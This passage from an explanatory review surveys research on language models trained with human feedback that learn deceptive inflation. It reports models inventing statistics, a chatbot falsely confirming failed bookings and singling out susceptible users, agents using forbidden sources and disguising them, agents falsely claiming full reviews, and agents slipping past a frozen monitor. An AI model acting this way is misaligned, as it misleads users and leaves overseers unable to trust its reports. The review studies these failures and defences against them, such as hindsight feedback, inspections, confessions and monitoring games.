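Apparent value and overestimation rose in all three cases, so the trained models show deceptive inflation relative to the models they started from. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption about right answers, because overestimation would have stayed level only if the share of right answers had risen by 17 points or more. Evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of reading questions after the model was trained with the task-specific reward, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

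The evaluators did not become less careful after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Before training, the model's wrong arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent and included more convincing fabrications, such as made-up statistics. Its programs became harder to read and better at passing the tests that evaluators wrote. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

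Evaluators in this study lacked time or skill. Those given a passage had all of it, but someone reading 250 words a minute would finish only about a fifth of it in three minutes. The programmers could run any test, but had to think of one that would expose the fault.

### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. In the reading task, the reward model scored each argument from the question, the two answers and the argument itself, without the passage. Arguments could therefore be rewarded for sounding right but could not be checked against the passage.

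The model being trained did get the passage, but the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and about 86–88% did not. A model that guessed on those questions and answered all the others correctly would be right about 56% of the time, little better than the roughly 52% measured before training. The model being trained therefore had almost no way to earn more reward except by becoming more persuasive.

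Wen and colleagues told their critics that these limits were part of the design, since real evaluators also work with limited information and often can't check a long source. They also said the deception was unintended, because they never prompted the models to mislead people or trained them on misleading examples. Chandna and colleagues replied that the paper doesn't mention the limits and that a developer would normally treat them as bugs.

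They then reran the reading task with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2. They also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but a further run suggests that the choice of model or the prompts also mattered. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose.

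They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's wrong answers were. Even if those answers were as convincing as in the original study, the average overestimation error could have fallen. If evaluators approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, the error would fall from 0.51 × 0.467 = 0.24 to 0.28 × 0.702 = 0.20. The model would be more misleading when wrong, but would not show deceptive inflation.

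Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they question whether this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF with paid evaluators. Their doubt seems justified for the reading task, because the model that fooled people had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

This criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but most descriptions were complete. Nobody has published a corrected run. The statistical evidence for this task is weaker, however, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049 for the rise in their error rates.

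The reward models in the reading task were closer to the theory's evaluator than the people were, because the models lacked information that more time could not have supplied. But the theory also assumes that the policy sees everything, and the policy in this task couldn't see most of the passage either.

### Hidden failures and flawed judgement in user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes a closer match to the theory. In one of its four settings, a user asks a chatbot to book a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket, and the chatbot's booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.

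Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round of training, the researchers collected conversations from the current chatbot, then trained it towards those with the highest ratings and away from those with the lowest. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried to book, or to discourage the user from travelling by commenting on the weather.

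This is very like Example A, with a false confirmation in place of a suppressed error message. Nothing in the conversation shows the user that the booking failed, but the researchers know it did. The ratings stand in for apparent value, and the reference is the safety-trained chatbot before it was trained on feedback. Assuming that a false confirmation is worth less to a traveller than an admitted failure, lying lowers true value while raising the ratings. The user overestimates the result, so this is deceptive inflation.

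The result doesn't show how often this would happen with real people. The users were simulated, and the tool's error message included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, which discouraged the natural honest reply of offering to try again. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but steered more users away from booking.

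In the other three settings, users ask for support with a personal problem, advice on a risky choice or an opinion on politics. They see the whole reply, but they reward agreement or encouragement that may harm them later. *RLHS* calls a user's failure to foresee such consequences "human misprediction" and distinguishes it from missing information. The two problems may also affect different people, since a hidden booking error can fool any user but only some users give harmful encouragement good ratings. In the support setting, the chatbot learned to single out susceptible users even when they made up only 2% of the total.

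*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted those three settings for 11 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the support setting (a correlation of −0.84 with size) but more when giving advice (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72). So larger models were not consistently safer or more dangerous under this kind of training. The study left out the booking task, so it doesn't show how size affects a model's tendency to hide failures.

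An older experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), also involved hidden actions. In one environment, a model earned a high reward by giving the answer a user wanted and secretly changing a file so that the answer looked true. The researchers had designed the rewards to be exploitable, so the experiment showed that a model could learn such behaviour but did not show that ordinary training would teach it. Lang and colleagues cite this study and the one by Wen and colleagues as evidence of behaviour consistent with deceptive inflation.

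### Agents that misreport their work

Agents offer more opportunities to test the theory because their tool calls leave a record. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* compares three small models before and after plain reinforcement learning. In one task, the agents searched for answers to factual questions and could also access a forbidden source that contained the correct answers.

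Before training, the models almost never used the forbidden source. Afterwards they used it for nearly every question, and the share they answered correctly without it fell to about zero. In a minority of cases they also passed off the forbidden source as an ordinary web search. The untrained models provide the reference, and correct answers obtained within the rules are a reasonable measure of true value. An evaluator who sees only the answer cannot tell how the agent found it. But the study did not measure what anyone believed, so calling the result overestimation assumes that users would expect the agent to follow the rules.

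But in a role-playing task where agents had to decide whether to admit a mistake or a hidden motive, the same kind of training cut one model's rate of deception by more than half. The paper's claim that training for task success pushed deception to nearly 100% in all tasks is therefore too strong.

For larger commercial models, the evidence mostly concerns how often misreporting happens. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five kinds of file review, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's limits. The researchers asked each agent to report how it had scoped the review, and compared the report with the record of what the agent had read. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

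Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In about 80% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. The table gives results for some of the models as shares of all their runs:

| Model | Covered every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
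| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

(Gemini refused three of the five tasks, so its row covers 40 runs instead of 100.)

These false claims concealed real failures. The researchers had planted defects, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file.

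The study measured what agents did and what they reported, but not what readers believed. Suppose a user values a complete review at 1 and an incomplete one at 0, and believes whatever the report says. The average overestimation error across all runs is then 0.36 if the user notices every unmentioned gap, and 0.55 if the user assumes the review was complete whenever the report mentions no gaps. The user's constraint is information if they have only the report, or time if they could open the full record but don't have an hour to read it.

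The study also doesn't compare these models with their versions from before training on feedback, so it can't show that the training caused the false claims or establish deceptive inflation, however misleading the reports are.

Developers now track this behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards (documents that describe a model's tests and risks) include scores for "false completion claims" by its Claude 5 models. In one card, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without checking them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up 22.58% of episodes of misaligned behaviour.

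### Looking for overjustification

None of these experiments was designed to find overjustification. When answers are either right or wrong, a model shows overjustification if, compared with the reference, it gives fewer right answers and evaluators reject fewer of its right answers.

The false-negative probability can fall just because the model gives fewer right answers for evaluators to reject, as with the robot hand that always misses. A useful experiment would therefore also report the share of *right* answers that evaluators reject.

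Wen and colleagues report neither figure, but calculations from their results suggest that underestimation rose by about 5 points in one reading experiment, fell by about 1 point in the other and stayed level in programming. In the experiment where underestimation fell, accuracy also fell, from about 52% to 50%, so the result may meet the literal definition of overjustification. But the changes are too small to mean much, and there is no sign that the model gave up accuracy to make its right answers easier to verify.

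A better hint comes from another of their experiments, which trained models directly on correctness, using the answer key for reading and the full set of tests for programming. The models gave more right answers, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. So overestimation must have fallen, underestimation must have risen, or both. In the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to choose "not sure", which counted as a rejection.

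This suggests that a right answer can be hard to recognise as right. If evaluators rejected many such answers from the model trained on correctness, that model would have a high underestimation error. A model trained to sound convincing could then have both a lower underestimation error and a lower true value, which would be overjustification. To check for this, researchers would need to count the right answers that evaluators rejected from each model. Even if they found overjustification, the clearer problem with the convincing model would be that evaluators approved so many of its wrong answers.

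Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Prasann Singhal and colleagues, *A Long Way to Go*, in which a model trained on a reward learned from users' votes produced long answers of lower quality. These answers resemble the verbose logs written by the agent in Example B, but length can raise a score for several reasons. The extra detail might help readers recognise good work, as overjustification requires, or make poor work look thorough, which would be inflation. The reward model might also have learned to prefer long answers that readers don't want.

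Training on preferences doesn't have to make answers longer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared two reward models, one of which also learned from people's written feedback. The language model trained with that reward model gave shorter answers than the other, and AI judges preferred its answers more often. The comparison didn't measure underestimation error, so it can't show whether the extra words in the longer answers had helped anyone recognise good work.

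Right-or-wrong tests also don't penalise verbosity. A correct answer scores 1 whether it takes ten seconds or ten minutes to read, so a model can waste its readers' time without lowering its score. An experiment on overjustification needs a true return that accounts for reading time, for instance by subtracting something for each minute.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen might be good subjects for an experiment on deceptive inflation and overjustification. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes automated evaluators that judge success from the user's instruction and the final state of the screen, and can produce both false positives and false negatives. If an agent saves a file correctly and then closes the window, the evaluator may see no sign of success. Training could teach the agent to reopen the file every time to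 prove that it is there, or to skip a useful last step that would hide the evidence. Researchers could check the computer itself for what the agent achieved, then compare both kinds of error before and after training.

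## Showing evaluators more instead of modelling their beliefs

The white lines in the robot hand's scene removed a blind spot without anyone having to work out what evaluators believed. If evaluators could see everything they cared about, apparent return would equal true return, and neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification could occur. Showing them everything is rarely practical, but developers can show them more than a clip or a log.

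Showing evaluators slightly more doesn't always help. In Example B, the log records failed NumPy installations but not successful ones, so stopping always looks better than the default command. If the log recorded neither, the default command would leave the same log as stopping, and the two would tie. If it recorded both, the default command would look worth its true value of 2 and would beat stopping. A developer who adds only error messages to a silent tool could therefore teach an agent to stop rather than try.

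### Feedback after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues ask evaluators for a rating only after they have seen the outcome. Customers who rate a shopping chatbot right after talking to it have to predict whether the product will suit them, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Waiting until they have received the product removes the need to predict.

Liang and colleagues calculate how much the remaining uncertainty can matter. Suppose the evaluator sees N steps of consequences and the reward in each step lies between r_min and r_max. The later, unseen steps can change the gap between two returns by at most

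γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. The limit covers only the unseen steps, so it holds only if the evaluator sees the earlier ones correctly.

Waiting for real consequences is slow and could harm people, so the researchers simulated them. In their main experiment, a chatbot knew the features and prices of three products, and a simulated customer had to ask it about them. The customer then decided whether to buy, and another language model call simulated the outcome. The true utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a required feature. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

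The table shows results for a chatbot based on Llama 2 7B. Ratings and utility both run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When the customer gave feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
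| DPO | After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The researchers also had 200 people use two chatbots trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Before learning the outcome, people rated them almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After learning it, they rated the immediate-feedback chatbot 2.65 and the hindsight chatbot 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second, and regret rates, based on whether buyers returned the product, were 64% and 23%. A company that compared the chatbots by asking customers straight after the conversation would have had no reason to choose the hindsight chatbot, even though it served them better.

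People who bought nothing received no new information before giving their second rating. If a chatbot wrongly told them that no product was suitable, they would never find out that they had missed a good one. Hindsight shows people the consequences of the choice they made, but the true return may also depend on the alternatives.

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator can help even if it is inaccurate, because the chatbot's conversation doesn't influence the simulator's predictions. The chatbot therefore can't gain by using the conversation to make those predictions more favourable. But it could still exploit a consistent error in them. If the simulator always predicted that cheap laptops would last for years, training would favour a chatbot that recommended them.

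In Example B, hindsight could prevent both failures. If the evaluator runs a program that needs NumPy before rating the agent, the program will work after a silent installation and fail if the agent stopped early. The evaluator can then correctly value the default command at 2, the verbose command at 1.5 and stopping at 0. A similar test would help less in Example A. CUDA doesn't work whether the agent hid a failed installation or honestly decided to stop, so the evaluator still can't distinguish the two unless the failed attempt causes some other visible problem.

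Hindsight therefore addresses inflation and overjustification only where the consequences reveal what the evaluator couldn't originally see. Belief modelling doesn't depend on this, but it does need an accurate account of what the evaluator believed. Hindsight also requires either a delay before each rating or a simulator good enough to replace the delay.

### A few full inspections among many cheap ones

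A developer could also pay someone to inspect the whole computer after some episodes and read only the log after the rest. In Example A, with a success rate and a suspicion of 0.5, a hidden failure looks worth −2 in the log and −5 on inspection. An open failure is worth −4 either way. Suppose that inspections are random, the agent earns its average rating, and the log reader's suspicion stays the same. If the developer inspects a share q of episodes, a hidden failure earns

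(1 − q) × (−2) + q × (−5) = −2 − 3q.

This is below −4 only if q is more than two thirds. If reading a log costs $0.10 and inspecting a computer costs $1, evaluating 100 episodes costs $10 with logs alone and $70.30 if evaluators inspect the computer in 67 episodes and read the log in the other 33.

The developer can inspect fewer episodes if it also penalises the agent for each hidden failure that an inspector finds. Inspecting only 10 of the 100 episodes lowers the cost to $19, but the agent must then lose more than 17 extra points of reward per failure found for hiding to leave it worse off.

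Fines don't prevent overjustification, because there is no misconduct to fine. When the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 0.9, the agent should stop after the drivers. But judging from the log, the evaluator values an honest stop at −4.4 and an open installation at −2.5, so the agent prefers the installation. Inspections can still help by showing that stopping is worth 1, but stopping earns the higher average only if the developer inspects more than 35% of episodes.

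These calculations assume that an inspection affects only the episode inspected. But a reward model with access to complete records might learn from a few inspections how to score other episodes. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied a similar problem with yes-or-no questions about language. They priced accurate answers at $1 each and answers from a small, unreliable model at $0.10 each. They trained Llama 3 8B on the cheap answers, then on the accurate ones.

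| Budget | Best share of cheap answers | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

If 90% of the answers are cheap ones, $257 buys about 1,200 cheap answers and 135 accurate ones, which splits the money almost evenly. Cheap answers are the better buy until the model has learned most of what it can from them, and after that accurate ones are worth their price. Someone with enough money for thousands of accurate answers doesn't need the cheap ones.

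These experiments are only loosely comparable to inspecting agents. A large model may have learned enough about language to avoid being misled by a small model's mistakes, whereas evaluators who read the same kind of log may all misjudge the same behaviour in the same way. The experiments also had no agent that could learn to exploit the errors.

The choice of what to inspect also matters more for agents. Mallen and Belrose raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, at a budget of $257, by buying accurate answers to the questions on which the model was least certain. But a blind spot need not produce any uncertainty. After enough comparisons, a program that learns from logs in Example A assigns a hidden failure a value of −2 with little uncertainty. Random inspections, or inspections of behaviours that leave the same log, would find this error more reliably than inspections guided by uncertainty.

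Full inspection can address both failures without requiring the developer to know what log readers believe. Unlike belief modelling, it requires inspectors who can see and understand everything important with the resources available.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, suggest telling the model how reliable each piece of feedback is. Every training prompt describes the evaluator, and after training the prompt describes a stricter evaluator than any used in training. In one experiment, a model checked users' answers to simple sums, but the reward for approving a wrong answer depended on how suggestible the evaluator was. When the prompt described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, the model approved 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. However, three of the nine training runs did not produce this improvement.

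In their other experiment, the method raised political even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8% when all the training data was biased. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the method reversed only part of the drop caused by the biased data. The method makes training only slightly more expensive, and in principle it could reduce both deceptive inflation and overjustification. But instead of tabulating evaluators' beliefs, the developer must be able to describe in words how evaluators go wrong, and then rely on the model to extrapolate from that description.

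### Asking the model what happened

An agent often has information that its evaluator lacks, so an obvious remedy is to ask the agent for it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why this is difficult. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted picture looks best. Some plans make the camera show a diamond without keeping the real one safe.

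More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, since a capable enough system might find plans that make every camera's footage misleading. They would rather extract from the prediction model whether the diamond is still there. To predict what a compromised camera will show, the model must in some sense represent that the camera is compromised.

They consider training the model on questions that people can answer with confidence, in the hope that it will also answer the harder ones honestly. Two quite different ways of answering would do equally well in that training:

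- A *direct translator* puts the model's own understanding of the situation into words.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the camera and says that.

Suppose the robot hand learns to answer questions about clips filmed from an angle that shows everything clearly. The direct translator and the human simulator both correctly report grasps, misses and poses. When the view is ambiguous and the robot is posing, the direct translator reports that the hand is empty, while the human simulator reports a probable grasp, as the trusting evaluator would. If people made mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator would fit those answers better because it would reproduce the mistakes.

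Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely, and it doesn't cover methods that also examine a model's internal workings.

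In a related result, *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) finds that a supervisor with limited resources who sees only a model's text can't distinguish an honest model from one that makes up plausible answers. The paper proposes giving the supervisor signals that the model can't control independently. By that standard, a computer's automatic record of an agent's commands is better evidence than the agent's summary of them.

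Confessions are meant to change what a model gains by answering honestly. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* cites a 2025 proposal for them by Manas Joglekar and colleagues, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After finishing a task, the model reports where it fell short of its instructions. The reward for this report depends on its honesty, and the report doesn't affect the reward for the task.

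In Example A, an agent that hid a failure would still earn −2 for the quiet log and could earn extra reward by admitting what it did. It would have no reason to lie in the confession, but also no reason to stop hiding failures from the log reader. If the developer used the confession to reduce the agent's reward for the task, the agent would again lose reward by confessing. Separately rewarded confessions are therefore better for discovering failures than for deterring them.

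Somebody also has to judge whether a confession is honest. If the judge misses the same things as the evaluator, a false claim that nothing went wrong gets the same reward as a true one. Training can use tasks for which the judge knows the truth, but the model might then learn to admit only what a judge could discover, which is another form of the human simulator's behaviour.

If the agent answered questions honestly and evaluators believed it, its answers would resolve both problems with little effort. They would reveal a hidden failure in Example A, and in Example B one sentence about a silent success could replace the verbose log. Unlike belief modelling, this remedy relies on the agent's honesty. It also assumes that the agent can recognise its own mistakes.

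### A monitor that learns alongside the agent

Li and colleagues, who object that belief models require someone to list the possible beliefs by hand, use a second AI system to check the agent's work. Their method is a game with three parts:

1. The agent does a task and receives a reward R_obs based on the limited view that an ordinary evaluator would have.
2. A monitor reads the complete record and either describes a deception or reports that there was none.
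3. A verifier, which doesn't change during training, checks the monitor's claim and gives it a score V.

A perfect verifier gives the monitor a score V, which is c for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for a false accusation or a missed deception. The monitor tries to maximise V, while the agent tries to maximise R_obs − λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

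The solution of the game is an equilibrium in which the monitor makes the best-scoring claim about every possible record and the agent does as well as it can against such a monitor. As follows from the work of Lang and colleagues, a bad policy can look best only if evaluators' errors favour it by enough to cover its lost value. The penalty is meant to cancel that advantage. With a perfect verifier, Li and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has an honest agent and an accurate monitor if some policy with the highest true value is honest and, for every dishonest policy,

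λ × (average verified score) > (J_obs − J for that policy) − (J_obs − J for the honest best policy).

In Example A, when the success rate and the suspicion are both 0.5, suppressing errors has an apparent value of 4.5 and a true value of 3, a difference of 1.5. Installing openly has a difference of 0. Suppose that c is 1 and that the monitor exposes every hidden failure. Hidden failures occur in half the episodes, so the average verified score is 0.5 and the condition requires λ to be above 3. A λ above 2 is enough against open installation, because the apparent value of suppressing errors is only 1 higher. The theorem's condition is stricter because it does not count the true value that the dishonest policy loses.

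Real verifiers make mistakes, so a second theorem allows an error of up to ε in the verifier's average score for any claim. The monitor stays accurate if ε is less than c/2. Suppose c is 1 and the agent was honest, so that a perfect verifier would give 0 for reporting no problem and −1 for a false accusation. If errors of 0.4 push these scores towards each other, they become −0.4 and −0.6, and the honest report still scores higher. With errors of 0.6, they become −0.6 and −0.4, and the false accusation scores higher. The penalty on the agent must also be large enough to work despite these errors.

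To reduce mistakes, the monitor must quote word for word both the suspicious behaviour and the evidence against it. A program checks that both quotations are in the record, and a language model judges whether they support the accusation. When the researchers removed the quotation check in a search task, the verifier approved about half of the claims it should have rejected, and agents used a forbidden source for almost every question.

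With the full design, the estimated error was 0.18c when Qwen3 8B was the verifier and 0.49c when Gemma 3 4B was, both below the limit. But these estimates use average rates of wrong verdicts, while the theorem limits the error for every possible record and claim. If the verifier consistently misjudges one kind of deception, the guarantee can fail even when the average error rate is low.

### How the monitoring game performed

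Li and colleagues tested the game on the same three small models and the same search and role-playing tasks they had used to study plain reinforcement learning. They added an online shopping task which, like the search task, included forbidden tools that made success easier. The table compares the game with plain reinforcement learning and with the best other result, which in one case came from the model before training.

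| Measure | Agent | Plain reinforcement learning | Best alternative | Monitoring game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in role-play (lower is better) | Gemma 3 4B | 93% | 60% | 6% |
| | Qwen3 4B | 77% | 22% | 9% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 31% | 18% | 7% |
| Correct answers within the rules | Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 21% | 38% |
| | Qwen3 4B | 0% | 28% | 47% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 0% | 38% | 47% |
| Successful purchases within the rules | Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 17% | 67% |
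| | Qwen3 4B | 2% | 16% | 80% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 0% | 81% | 86% |

On average, the game beat the best alternative by 26.0 percentage points in role-play, 15.3 in search and 39.8 in shopping. The advantage in shopping varied widely between models. For Qwen3 8B, it was about 5 points, which is smaller than the stated uncertainty of either result.

The monitor had to keep learning to respond to new ways of avoiding detection, so the researchers updated it several times for each update of the agent. When they froze the monitor but kept the rest of the design, Qwen3 8B deceived in 97% of role-play cases, far more than after plain reinforcement learning. They attribute this to an agent eventually finding wording that a fixed monitor misses, which training then makes common.

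A smaller, older model monitored Qwen3 8B about as well, with 6% deception in role-play, 48% correct answers and 85% successful purchases. This is encouraging for supervising more capable agents, but the verifier was still Qwen3 8B, so the agent had a supervisor as capable as itself.

The tasks also made the monitor's job fairly easy. The tools' documentation stated that the agents weren't allowed to use them, and each use left a line in the record that the monitor could quote. In role-play, a private work log described the agent's wrongdoing. The reward model in that task could also read the log, so it lacked skill rather than information. A monitor would have more trouble with an agent whose report depended on a false assumption that nothing in the record contradicted.

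Unlike belief modelling, the game needs no description of what evaluators think, but it needs a complete record and a verifier that can recognise a valid accusation. It also needs a second model during training and a check of the monitor's claims about every episode.

The game addresses inflation but does little about overjustification. In Example B, a doubtful evaluator values the default command at −0.25 and the verbose one at 1.5. Both are honest, so neither is penalised, and the agent chooses the verbose command even though it is actually worth less. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which guarantee only that the agent is honest, not that it is the best one. Early stopping could also go unpenalised if the monitor treats it as an ordinary failure to finish a task, even when an optimistic evaluator credits the agent with work it never did.

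The monitor can't correct an evaluator who underrates the agent, because the training procedure lets the monitor's claims lower the agent's reward but never raise it. A different design could also raise the reward when the monitor finds evidence of good work that the evaluator missed. In Example B, a verified report of a silent success would raise that success's rating from 0.5 to its true value of 5, and the default command would then score 2, compared with 1.5 for the verbose one.
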